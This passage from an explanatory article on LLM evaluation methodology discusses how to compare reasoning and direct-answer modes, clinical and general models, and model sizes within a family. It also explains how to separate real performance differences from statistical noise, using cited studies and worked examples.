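The NYU team suggested that general models' size and broad reasoning ability may matter more than domain-specific tuning. Their study can't show this, because the makers of the clinical tools don't disclose what is in them. Spichak describes OpenEvidence as a language model trained on medical literature. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of earlier evaluations, describes a system that retrieves passages from selected sources and cites them. Both descriptions could be true, but outsiders don't know which underlying model OpenEvidence uses or how much medical training it has had.

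The general models could also search the web, so the study compared two sets of models with retrieval. The gap between them could come from the underlying models, any medical training, the documents available, the quality of the search, the standing instructions or the website. OpenEvidence could have excellent medical training and still lose to GPT-5.2 if its underlying model were weak.

The studies that favour clinical tools have the same limitation. They show that some specialised products answer better than general models under certain conditions, but Feng and colleagues credit "targeted engineering and customization" without separating its parts. A product could owe its whole advantage to a good medical library, so these results don't contradict Jeong and colleagues, who tested medical training without retrieval and found that it rarely helped.

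Researchers could test how medical training affects such a product by comparing an open medical model with the general model it was built on, using the same library, search software and instructions for both. A hospital that only needs to choose a product can skip this test and compare the products directly. It should collect the test questions from doctors across its departments, because questions taken from one product's records may favour that product.

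## Comparing reasoning models with models that answer directly

The comparison between reasoning and direct answering is the easiest one to spoil, because reasoning happens during the test itself. A token limit, one line in the prompt or a wrong setting can shorten or stop it, while hardly affecting a model that answers in ten words. Code or medical training is fixed in a model's weights, so a careless test may measure its effect badly but can't remove it.

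### How the set-up can spoil the result

An output cap is the maximum number of tokens a model may produce per item, and it often includes the reasoning. A model that reaches the cap while it is still reasoning returns no answer, and the scorer counts the item as wrong. If t is the share of items on which this happens and a is the model's accuracy on the rest, then:

recorded score = (1 − t) · a

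Suppose a direct model scores 78%, and a reasoning model correctly answers 84% of the items it finishes. If the cap stops the reasoning model on 8% of items and those count as wrong, it scores 77.3% and appears worse than the direct model. Models tend to reason longest on hard items, so a cap mostly cuts off those. The results can look like evidence that reasoning fails on hard problems.

*SyntaxBench* reports a "non-thinking" run of DeepSeek-R1-32B in which the model still reasoned. This run had a cap of 2,048 tokens, compared with 8,192 for the ordinary run. With four solved examples in the prompt, 37.7% of the "non-thinking" responses had no usable answer, compared with 2.7% in the ordinary run. The average score over six tasks fell from 0.697 to 0.515. The cap was probably not the only cause, because the "non-thinking" run scored zero on one task for which the ordinary run used an average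 of only 1,555 reasoning tokens, which is below the cap. The software had also stopped tracking the reasoning separately, so the scoring program may have missed some answers.

An instruction such as "respond with only the letter" can also favour reasoning models. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Qwen3 still reasoned at length after this instruction, because it reasons in a separate block of text before the answer. A model that works through problems in the answer itself may obey and skip the steps, which can lower a general-purpose model's score considerably. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models without a reasoning mode, or with it turned off, to work step by step on a test of tracking people's beliefs. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.665 to 0.723, and Qwen3-32B's from 0.525 to 0.647.

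Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards can change its score, even though the explanation comes too late for the model to use. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. This raised scores over direct answering in about 85% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. Most gains were below three points, but Qwen3.5-9B went from 43.6% to 58.7% on GPQA's science questions. A report that says only that a model "answered directly" therefore leaves out whether the prompt also asked for a justification, which can affect the result.

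Sampling settings are another problem, because a developer may recommend or allow different settings when reasoning is on. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) ran three models at temperature 0 but left Claude and GPT-5.5 at their defaults, partly because Anthropic forbids temperature 0 when Claude's extended thinking is on. A causal comparison of Claude's two modes therefore has to use a temperature that both allow.

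Finally, the setting that turns reasoning on may not work. *SyntaxBench* concludes that reasoning made practically no difference to Gemma 4 31B on four tasks that it could already do well. But with four examples in the prompt, the model's scores were identical in both modes on four of the six tasks, and the log shows zero reasoning tokens with reasoning on, so the model may never have reasoned. Alternatively, the log may be wrong, since it also shows zero for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, on several tasks. Researchers should confirm that the number of reasoning tokens changed before they interpret a score.

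### A careful test of "some" and "or"

*Entertain, then Cancel*, from October 2026, shows how to run the switch well. People who hear "Some boys play" usually assume that not all of them do, although in strict logic the sentence is true even if every boy plays. The researchers gave models sentences like this and asked whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. They did the same for "or", which people often take to mean "but not both". Both readings are defensible, so the test measures how a model interprets the sentence rather than its accuracy.

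Qwen3's prompts were identical with reasoning on and off, except for an empty reasoning block. The researchers used the same sampling settings in both modes, ran every condition three times and compared the modes item by item. They developed their prompts on one half of the items and reported results from the other half.

Reasoning made most models more literal. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered the share of answers that read "some" as "not all" by 28.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 16.7 to 41.0). Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal about "some", "or" or both, whereas chance alone would produce about two. GPT-5 also became more literal when its reasoning effort rose from minimal to high, but DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some". The evidence is weaker for open models that have no switch for turning reasoning off, because the researchers had to give them an empty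 reasoning block, which was not part of their training.

The effect of reasoning also depended on the form of the question. When the team reworded it so that "no" became the everyday reading, reasoning made Qwen3-8B less literal. In a three-way choice without "yes" or "no", reasoning again made the model more literal, by 34 points on "some". With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less literal in the yes/no format and more literal in the three-way one, so a study using only one format could have reported either result.

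A tight limit on reasoning would have reversed the main finding as well. The table shows how the share of "not all" readings in Qwen3-8B changed, compared with no reasoning:

| Limit on reasoning | Change in "not all" readings, in points |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 |
| Model stops by itself | −28.2 |

Missing answers can't explain this reversal, because the researchers made the model answer when it reached the limit. Its reasoning tends to support the everyday reading at first and reject it later. A researcher who allowed only 128 tokens would have concluded that reasoning makes Qwen3-8B much less literal.

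### Sentiment analysis and the choice of design

Turning reasoning on and off in a single model doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training on the weights, because both settings use the same weights. Comparing sibling checkpoints, one trained to reason and one not, includes that effect. Comparing unrelated models also introduces differences in size and generation.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, used the first two designs on sentiment analysis (labelling the opinion or emotion in a text). They tested 12 pairs of models or modes on three datasets, with seven different numbers of examples in the prompt, for a total of 504 configurations. Seven pairs compared the same weights with reasoning on and off, and the other five compared a DeepSeek reasoning model with its general counterpart.

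The next table shows how often the reasoning model scored higher than the model that answers directly. It compares each pair twice per dataset, once without examples and once using each model's best score across the seven settings.

| Dataset | Labels | Reasoning better, same weights | Reasoning better, separate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 6 of 14 | 2 of 10 |
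| Emotions in social media posts | 27 | 12 of 14 | 5 of 10 |

On film reviews, turning reasoning on usually helped slightly in the seven models that let users switch it on or off, but the separate reasoning models never beat their counterparts. The separate models' extra training may have made them somewhat worse at simple labelling. The two groups also contain different models, so the difference in design may not fully explain the conflicting results.

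The loss of up to 19.9 points that Huang and Wang highlight on film reviews comes from a single comparison without examples, in which DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9. With examples, both scored 99.3. A much smaller version of R1, with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.2 without examples. The full model's low score therefore looks more like trouble with the answer format than a failure to recognise a positive review.

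They conclude that reasoning helps more as the number of labels grows. They point out that the pattern holds across model families, but every family was tested on the same three datasets, which also differ in subject and style. The gains from turning reasoning on also don't rise steadily with the number of labels. The gain on the 27 emotions is more convincing. It averaged 4.3 points without examples and 3.4 at the best scores, and both exceptions came from Granite 3.3 2B, the smallest model.

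Adding examples to the prompt sometimes gave the same benefit as reasoning with less computation. On Amazon reviews, reasoning raised Magistral-24B's score from 66.1 to 78.3 when the prompt contained no examples. With examples and no reasoning, the model scored 81.6, slightly higher than with both.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Gong and colleagues tested it with three benchmarks. HiToM has questions about where one character thinks another believes an object is, with up to four levels of nested belief. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table shows the reasoning model's lead in percentage points.

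| Comparison | Design | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, on and off | Same weights | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, on and off | Same weights | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | Sibling checkpoints | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| o4-mini and GPT-4o | Closed models | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| o3 and GPT-4o | Closed models | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |

Reasoning models scored higher than models that answer directly in every comparison on ToMBench and lower in every comparison on ToMATO. A study that used only one of these benchmarks would have led to a confident conclusion about reasoning and theory of mind that results on the other contradict.

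Gong and colleagues explain the losses as a collapse of slow thinking, in which longer reasoning leads models to wrong answers. On HiToM, a simpler possible explanation is that many of DeepSeek-R1's errors are unfinished answers. The researchers capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and the model's errors cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. That is about as long as the cap allows, since English text averages roughly four to five characters per token.

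Their experiment with Qwen3-8B fits this explanation. When they stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, above the 0.558 it scored without reasoning. They also found that removing the multiple-choice options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.549 to 0.691, and concluded that it had been matching options instead of deducing the answer. But HiToM questions can have 15 options, so removing them may also have shortened the model's reasoning.

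Truncation explains less on ToMATO. Stopping Qwen3-32B's reasoning at 1,000 tokens raised its score only from 0.714 to 0.728, just below the 0.732 it reached without reasoning. Either explanation could account for the results of OpenAI's o3 on HiToM, where its score fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. Knowing the share of responses that ended without an answer would help to decide between the two explanations.

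### Characters and mathematics

Tasks about individual letters are awkward for language models because a single token often contains several letters. One *SyntaxBench* task asks whether a string is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. Qwen3.6-27B judged 800 strings in each condition:

| Solved examples in the prompt | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
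| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Reasoning helped when the prompt contained no examples and hurt when it contained one or four. The cap can't be responsible, because every response had a readable answer. With four examples, reasoning mainly made the model miss more real palindromes. It recognised 77% of them, compared with 91% when it answered directly. *SyntaxBench* suggests that the reasoning text interferes with a task the model can already do, but this doesn't explain why reasoning helped without examples.

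Mathematics gives reasoning its clearest advantage, as in the gain of up to 20 points from switching it on in Apertus 1.5 8B.

Part of reasoning models' advantage may come from recovering after mistakes. Nyandwi and colleagues looked at responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one flaw, such as an invalid step. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of these flawed responses, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On the logic test LogiQA2, the ordinary models recovered more often, in 24.5% of flawed responses compared with 11.1%. These figures exclude flawless responses, so they don't measure either group's overall accuracy. The results suggest that extra reasoning is most useful when a model can check its work, as it often can with a calculation.

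### Effort labels

Madur asked five models for moral judgements on 100 scenarios, such as variants of the trolley problem, with reasoning at its lowest or off and then at a setting meant to be light. The number of reasoning tokens per response varied 80-fold:

| Model | Setting with reasoning | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On, limit of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% |
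| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | On | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | On | 2,639 | 9% |

GPT-5.5 at "medium" used less than a sixth as many reasoning tokens as Gemini at "low". Comparing two providers' models "at medium effort" therefore doesn't equalise how much they reason. Limits are also a poor guide to actual use, since Claude used about 3% of its limit.

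Claude's moral judgements may look unusually stable in the last column because it used only 33 tokens, a sentence or two, which left little room to revise them. Gemini's result lacks a baseline without reasoning. Google doesn't let users turn this model's reasoning off completely, so Madur compared minimal reasoning with low. Each model's two settings can still be compared with each other, but a comparison between providers should give the average number of reasoning tokens beside every score.

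### Equal settings, equal budgets and score-cost curves

The simplest comparison runs the same model with reasoning on and off, keeping the prompt and all other settings the same. The output token limit should be high enough that almost every response finishes. This comparison shows what happens when a user turns reasoning on, but the two modes may cost very different amounts.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items. Direct answering gets 780 right and uses 400 tokens per item. Reasoning gets 840 right and uses 6,000 tokens per item. The price of each additional correct answer is the extra tokens divided by the extra accuracy:

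(6,000 − 400) / (0.84 − 0.78) ≈ 93,000 tokens

Reasoning uses about 7,100 tokens per correct answer overall, but direct answering would have got most of those items right. Each additional correct answer takes about 93,000 tokens, which would cost about 93 cents at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. Whether that is worth paying depends on the consequences of a wrong answer.

The 60 additional correct answers are also a net figure, because reasoning can turn right answers into wrong ones. On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it, and 39 only without it. Reasoning changed the outcome on 88 questions, for a net gain of 10.

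Giving both models an equal token budget shows what direct answering could achieve with the resources that reasoning uses. With 6,000 tokens per item, the direct model could answer 15 times and return its most common answer. If this raised its score to 81%, reasoning's six-point lead would halve. Repeated answers help less when a model keeps making the same mistake, so researchers have to measure the gain. They could also limit the reasoning model to fewer tokens, provided they make it answer when it reaches the limit, because cutting it off would bring back the truncation problem.

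Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, so the most informative comparison tests several and plots score against cost. Two more invented configurations show why:

| Configuration | Correct out of 1,000 | Tokens per item |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 780 | 400 |
| Reasoning, low effort | 820 | 1,500 |
| Direct answering, most common of five answers | 800 | 2,000 |
| Reasoning, high effort | 840 | 6,000 |

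Low-effort reasoning scores higher than the five direct answers and uses fewer tokens, so it is the better choice. A single direct answer, low-effort reasoning and high-effort reasoning form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no alternative to any of them is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Moving from a single direct answer to low effort takes 27,500 more tokens per additional correct answer, and moving from low to high effort takes 225,000. The earlier figure of 93,000 is an average over both steps.

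Huang and Wang drew such curves for sentiment analysis, plotting scores against seconds per item. On film reviews, the frontier was nearly flat and consisted mainly of direct models, which already scored 97 to 99. On the 27 emotions, it was steeper and included more reasoning models. At its best scores, Qwen3-14B gained 6.6 points from reasoning and took about 8 times as long, while Magistral-24B gained 8.8 points but took 54 times as long. Huang and Wang left DeepSeek-R1 and V3 off the curves because those two ran on DeepSeek's servers and the others on a local machine, so their times weren't comparable.

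Token counts are a reasonable measure of resource use within one model. For comparing different models, money or time is usually better, because models differ in price per token and in how much text a token holds. The total should include hidden reasoning and any examples added to the prompt.

A curve can also include combinations of direct answers and reasoning. The firm choosing a model for database queries could answer every request directly and use reasoning only when the database returns an error. Suppose 120 of the direct model's 220 wrong queries produce an error, and reasoning fixes 60 of those 120. The firm would get 840 queries right, the same as with high-effort reasoning on every request, but would use about 1,120 tokens per request instead of 6,000.

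## Testing the effect of size within a model family

Larger models cost more to run, so buyers want to know whether the extra parameters improve the results. An evaluator can test this by running models of different sizes from the same family and generation on the same items, with the same prompt and settings.

The firm choosing a model for database queries can start with the smallest size and move up until one is good enough. A researcher who wants to attribute the rise in performance to size has to check what else changes from one size to the next.

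### What else changes between rungs

The training method may change with model size, since some developers, such as Qwen3's, distil only their smaller models. If distillation makes small models more capable than ordinary training would, comparing sizes within the family will understate the benefit of size.

Training length can differ too. The small Apertus 1.5 model had about twice as much continued pretraining as the large one. Even when models share a training recipe, some settings need adjusting for size. *DeepSeek-R1* produced six smaller reasoning models by training existing models on the same 800,000 examples, but the initial learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, was five times higher for the 1.5B model than for the 70B one.

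A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameters and its active parameters. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active parameters determine how much computing it does per token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. It therefore has almost ten times as many parameters as an ordinary 70B model but uses only about half as many per token.

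Compressing the models' weights by different amounts also confounds a comparison of sizes. The default R1 downloads in Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, mostly avoid this problem. The 70B file is 43 gigabytes and the 8B file is 5.2 gigabytes, which is about 5 bits per parameter for both. Equal compression can still harm one model more than the other.

### How much a short ladder can show

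Suppose size has no effect and the scores fall in random order, without ties. With n sizes there are n! possible orders, and only one of them rises at every step:

| Sizes tested | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 |

Scores that rise with size across three models are weak evidence that size matters. Ghaleb's three general Qwen2.5 models showed this pattern on configuration files, for example, but a random order would produce it one time in six. Reporting only the best-looking of ten such families can be even more misleading. If size had no effect in any of them, there would still be an 84% chance that at least one showed the pattern.

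Scores that don't rise with every step up in size are also weak evidence against an effect of size. Suppose each larger model really is better, but the test is so small that it puts any two neighbouring sizes in the wrong order one time in six. A comparison of three sizes would then contain at least one reversal about 30% of the time.

Agreement across several model families is usually more convincing than a trend within one family, even one with many sizes. In three families with three sizes each, scores would rise with every increase in size by chance only one time in 216. This would happen far less often in a single family with nine sizes, but its developer may have trained the larger models for longer or on better data, which could produce the same pattern however many sizes there are. Several developers are less likely to have made the same choices.

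### Thirty models writing TLA+

TLA+ is a language for describing exactly how a system, such as a database spread over many computers, should behave. Amazon and Microsoft have used it to verify their designs. Only a few hundred public examples exist, so language models have had little TLA+ to learn from.

Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 models on writing it. They collected 205 specifications with comments in ordinary language and set 31 aside for testing. Five of those lacked comments or a file that the checking software needed, which left 26. The team ran 25 open models through Ollama, once per item, with four kinds of prompt:

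- **Few-shot:** three solved examples, followed by the description.
- **Progressive:** the same kind of examples, plus messages that guide the model through the parts of a specification.
- **Half completion:** the first half of the correct specification, for the model to finish.
- **Fill-in-middle:** the first and last 30% of the specification, with the middle missing.

The SANY parser checked whether each result was valid TLA+. A second program, TLC, then explored the possible states of a small version of the system to check its behaviour.

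| Prompt | Passed SANY, out of 650 | Passed TLC, out of 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 173 | 0 |
| Progressive | 162 | 56 |
| Half completion | 80 | 0 |
| Fill-in-middle | 92 | 0 |

Bisharat and colleagues conclude that only progressive prompting produces specifications that behave correctly. But they attribute 97 to 99% of the TLC failures under the other three prompts to infrastructure, such as modules that TLC could not find. When they gave the few-shot prompt to five closed models, GPT-5 passed TLC on 7 of the 26 items. The zero scores under the other three prompts therefore probably reflect problems with the testing software as well as the models' mistakes.

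They also conclude that model size doesn't predict quality. Their main example is DeepSeek R1, whose 8B version did far better than its 70B version. They suggest that larger models rely more on common programming languages, while training on reasoning helps a small model work out TLA+'s structure.

### The R1 models have different parents

The table shows how many of the 26 items each R1 model passed. The TLC column covers only progressive prompting.

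| R1 model | Built from | Few-shot | Progressive | Half completion | Fill-in-middle | TLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 8B | Probably Qwen3 8B | 22 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

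The 8B model did worse than the 70B one on half completion and tied with it on fill-in-middle, although Bisharat and colleagues write that the 8B model beat the 70B one with every kind of prompt. Both tasks are poor tests. All 25 models passed one particular item on both, and Qwen3 30B passed three half-completion items despite writing almost nothing, so some of the supplied text must have been nearly valid by itself.

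The 8B model's lead on the other two prompts is much too large to be due to chance, and the smaller model is the better choice of the two for TLA+. But the lead doesn't show the effect of size, because the two models were derived from different parent models.

The 8B model could have been built from either Llama or Qwen3, because DeepSeek's page on Hugging Face lists an 8B R1 model of each kind. The study gives only Ollama's label, "r1:8b". That label originally pointed to the Llama version, but Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, noticed that it had switched to "a completely different base model" when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. Ollama now lists the Qwen3 version under the label. The team probably ran that version, because the study also includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which came out in August 2025, after the switch.

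In that case, the 8B and 70B models differ in size, in the developer and generation of their parent models, and in the version of R1 they learned from. If the team used the older file instead, size is still confounded with the parent model, because DeepSeek built that 8B model from the base version of Llama 3.1 and the 70B model from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3.

The choice of parent model can matter more than size. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B beat Llama-3.3-70B both before and after the two models were trained on R1's outputs.

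The TLA+ study also tested the 70B R1 model's parent, Llama 3.3 70B. The parent passed SANY on 11 few-shot items and 18 progressive ones, while the R1 model passed 0 and 3. The two are the same size, so size can't explain the R1 model's poor result. The reasoning training may have hurt its performance, or the study's software may have handled its output badly.

The fairest size comparison in the table is between the 14B and 32B models, which DeepSeek built from general Qwen2.5 models. The 32B model passed SANY more often than the 14B with three of the four prompts and equally often with the fourth. Each model passed TLC once.

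### The study's other evidence on size and code

The Qwen3 models are better suited than the R1 models to testing the effect of size, although their training methods may differ. With progressive prompting, the 4B, 30B and 235B models passed TLC on 1, 10 and 12 items, and SANY on 1, 11 and 21. Bisharat and colleagues instead emphasise the few-shot results, in which the 30B model passed SANY on 23 items and the 235B model on 22.

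A difference of one item means very little here, because two entries that are almost certainly the same model differ by that much on each completion task. The study lists Llama 3.3 as both "70b" and "latest", but Meta released it only at 70 billion parameters.

Even the rise in Qwen3's TLC scores depends on whether one counts total or active parameters. The two larger models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, are mixtures of experts with about 3 and 22 billion active parameters, as their names indicate. Ordered by active parameters, the 30B model comes before the 4B one, and the scores are 10, 1 and 12.

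LLaMA is the third family cited as evidence against an effect of size. Bisharat and colleagues write that the 1B model passed SANY on 12 progressive items, more than any other LLaMA model, but their table lists 18 for the 70B model. The LLaMA models also come from four different releases, so they differ in more than size.

With 26 items, each one is worth nearly 4 percentage points. Some items, such as "MultiPaxos" and "MultiPaxos_MC", also appear to describe the same system, so the test provides less independent evidence than 26 separate systems would. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) describes another test, in which models convert Python programs to TLA+. Qwen3-32B produced specifications that ran in 39.5% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 16.0%, although the two figures may come from different prompts.

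Bisharat and colleagues' claim about code models has similar problems. They say code models consistently did worse than general ones because patterns learned from languages such as Python and Java interfered. The next table shows the average number of items that passed SANY.

| Models | Few-shot | Progressive | Half completion | Fill-in-middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labelled as code models | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
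| Other 21 | 7.9 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The code models did better on half completion, and much of their deficit elsewhere probably comes from size and age. The study compares them with Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger and mostly newer. CodeLlama and Mistral, a general model, both have 7 billion parameters in their default versions. Across the four prompts, in table order, CodeLlama passed 3, 2, 5 and 3 items, and Mistral passed 3, 3, 2 and 3. Granite 3.3, one of the four code models, is arguably a general model as well.

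The evidence for interference is also mixed. TLA+ doesn't use semicolons as many programming languages do, so stray ones could be a sign of interference from those languages. But with progressive prompts, they appeared in 31% of files from each of Granite and Mistral. With few-shot prompts, the highest rate was 35%, from the reasoning model QwQ.

### Modelling family and size together

Researchers can combine many short ladders in one statistical model. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, did this with 30 families and 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They assume that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine the benchmark scores. Each skill follows this equation:

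skill = α(family) + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s · log t

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. α is the family's starting level, which covers everything else its developer did well or badly. The β terms are the same for every family, so the same increase in size and training adds equally to every family's skills. Another formula converts the skills into benchmark scores.

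The families share the β terms, so one tested model is enough to estimate a family's starting level. Maia Polo and colleagues checked this by using only the smallest member of a family to predict the scores of its larger members. The prediction errors were generally similar to or smaller than those of the alternatives they tried.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to 285 models in 170 families, counting each fine-tuned version as a separate family. They treat a family's starting level as a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their estimates therefore make it possible to compare the effect of size with the usual differences between families. The size increase that equals one standard deviation between families is:

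size factor = exp(1 / (β₁ + β₃ ln t)), with t in trillions of tokens

| Skill | β₁ (size) | β₂ (tokens) | Size factor at 1 trillion tokens | Size factor at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.432 | 0.774 | 10 | 7 |
| Following instructions | 0.190 | 0.324 | 190 | 5 |
| Common sense | 0.840 | 0.384 | 3 | 4 |
| Logic and language | 0.656 | 0.445 | 5 | 4 |

At 15 trillion tokens, for example, belonging to a family one standard deviation above average improves a model's performance in mathematics as much as having seven times the parameters. The figure of 190 is very uncertain because the estimated effect of size on instruction following is small at that point.

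Given these estimates, reversals like the one between the R1 models are unsurprising. If an 8B model and a 70B model came from two families picked at random, and both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the 8B model would be better at mathematics an estimated 22% of the time or so.

The estimates describe associations in leaderboard data from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2 period, so they may not fit current models. They also depend on how the researchers define the skills. Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning, which included mathematics, depended mainly on size and only slightly on training tokens. Cai and colleagues treated mathematics as a separate skill and found that it was more strongly linked to training tokens. *AI Cartography* (2026) proposes a related model with a separate term for each contributor, since models from the same contributor aren't independent evidence.

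For an untested family, Cai and colleagues' model predicts that skills will rise with size at the usual rate from an average starting level. The predicted rise is more dependable than the starting level, which could be well above or below average. Testing one small member of the family would narrow this range considerably.

Cai and colleagues also withheld ten models and predicted their scores with 95% intervals, which contained nearly all of the actual scores. However, each of those models had smaller relatives in the data, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for an entirely new family. Maia Polo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it usually needs at least one tested model from the family. A version that used the same starting level for every family avoided this need and worked well on some benchmarks.

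Cai and colleagues' intervals were much wider for GPQA's science questions and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where scores didn't rise cleanly with size. If the firm finds a promising new family, it can run the smallest model on its own queries and use results from families it has already tested at several sizes to estimate how much better a larger one might score. It should still test the larger model before paying for it.

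## Telling a real difference from noise

Suppose the firm that wants database queries runs two models on 200 real requests from its staff. Model A gets 140 right (70%) and model B gets 128 right (64%). Before it pays more for A, the firm needs to know how likely two equally good models are to show a 6-point gap by chance.

### Where the noise comes from

The 200 requests are a sample. Another 200 would contain a different mix of easy and hard ones, which might suit B. A model can also answer the same request differently each time, because the software usually adds some randomness when it picks each token. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two effects data noise and prediction noise. Requests that share a source give the firm less information than the same number of unrelated ones. For example, a model that misreads one badly labelled table may fail all ten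 requests about it.

When the items are independent, the variance of a model's average score is:

variance = (D + V / K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of answers per item. D measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and V measures how much its score varies between repeated answers to the same item. Adding items shrinks the whole expression, while increasing the number of answers per item shrinks only V / K.

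Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance in that chance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between repeated answers to the same item is 1/6. Sampling four answers per item instead of one halves the variance of the mean score, but more repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds in total.

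Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove prediction noise, even though it takes less compute than repeated sampling. In a true/false version of his example, the model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each item right every time or wrong every time. V falls to zero, but D triples to 1/4. The variance with one answer per item is the same as before, and sampling more answers can no longer reduce it.

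### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

How much of this noise matters depends on the claim. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact items in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all potential items that resemble them.

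The items in a benchmark are fixed, so only prediction noise affects an estimate of accuracy on them. A researcher who runs a benchmark five times and reports the spread of the scores has measured only this noise. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, an AI-agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on prediction noise.

A claim about which model to choose is nearly always about generalized accuracy, because the firm's staff will send new requests rather than the same 200. The exception is a job that consists of the test items themselves, such as sorting one closed archive of documents. According to NIST's summary of the report, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

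Generalized accuracy still applies only to the kinds of items in the test. A random sample of last month's requests supports a claim about similar requests, but provides little evidence about how a model would perform for a department that has never sent any.

### Standard errors for a score and for a gap

A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If an item is either right or wrong, and each model answers once, the standard error of A's score is:

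SE(A) = √(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the share of items that A gets right. If two models took different items, or only their total scores are public, the standard error of the gap between them is:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

When both took the same items, a paired comparison is usually more precise. It looks only at the items on which the models differ, since the others can't separate them:

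SE(paired) = √((u + v − (u − v)²) / n)

Here u is the share of items that only A solves, and v is the share that only B solves. In each case, a 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

In the firm's test, A solved 30 requests that B did not, and B solved 18 that A did not. The models' standard errors are 3.2 and 3.4 points, so the unpaired standard error of the difference is 4.7 points and the interval runs from −3.2 to 15.2. The paired standard error is 3.4 points and the interval runs from −0.7 to 12.7. Pairing narrows the interval considerably, but it still includes zero.

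The same scores could have come from very different patterns of disagreement:

| Only A right | Only B right | Gap, in points | Paired standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 6 | 1.7 | 2.7 to 9.3 |
| 30 | 18 | 6 | 3.4 | −0.7 to 12.7 |
| 60 | 48 | 6 | 5.2 | −4.2 to 16.2 |

In the top row, A solves every item that B solves and 12 more, which is good evidence that A is better. In the bottom row, the models have such different strengths that the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. A reader who sees only the two scores can't distinguish these cases, which is a strong reason to publish results item by item.

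The sign test is a quick check. If the models were equally good, each of the 48 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time.

None of this shows that A and B are equal. The interval includes leads of more than 12 points, and A is still the better guess if the two cost the same.

### How large the noises are in practice

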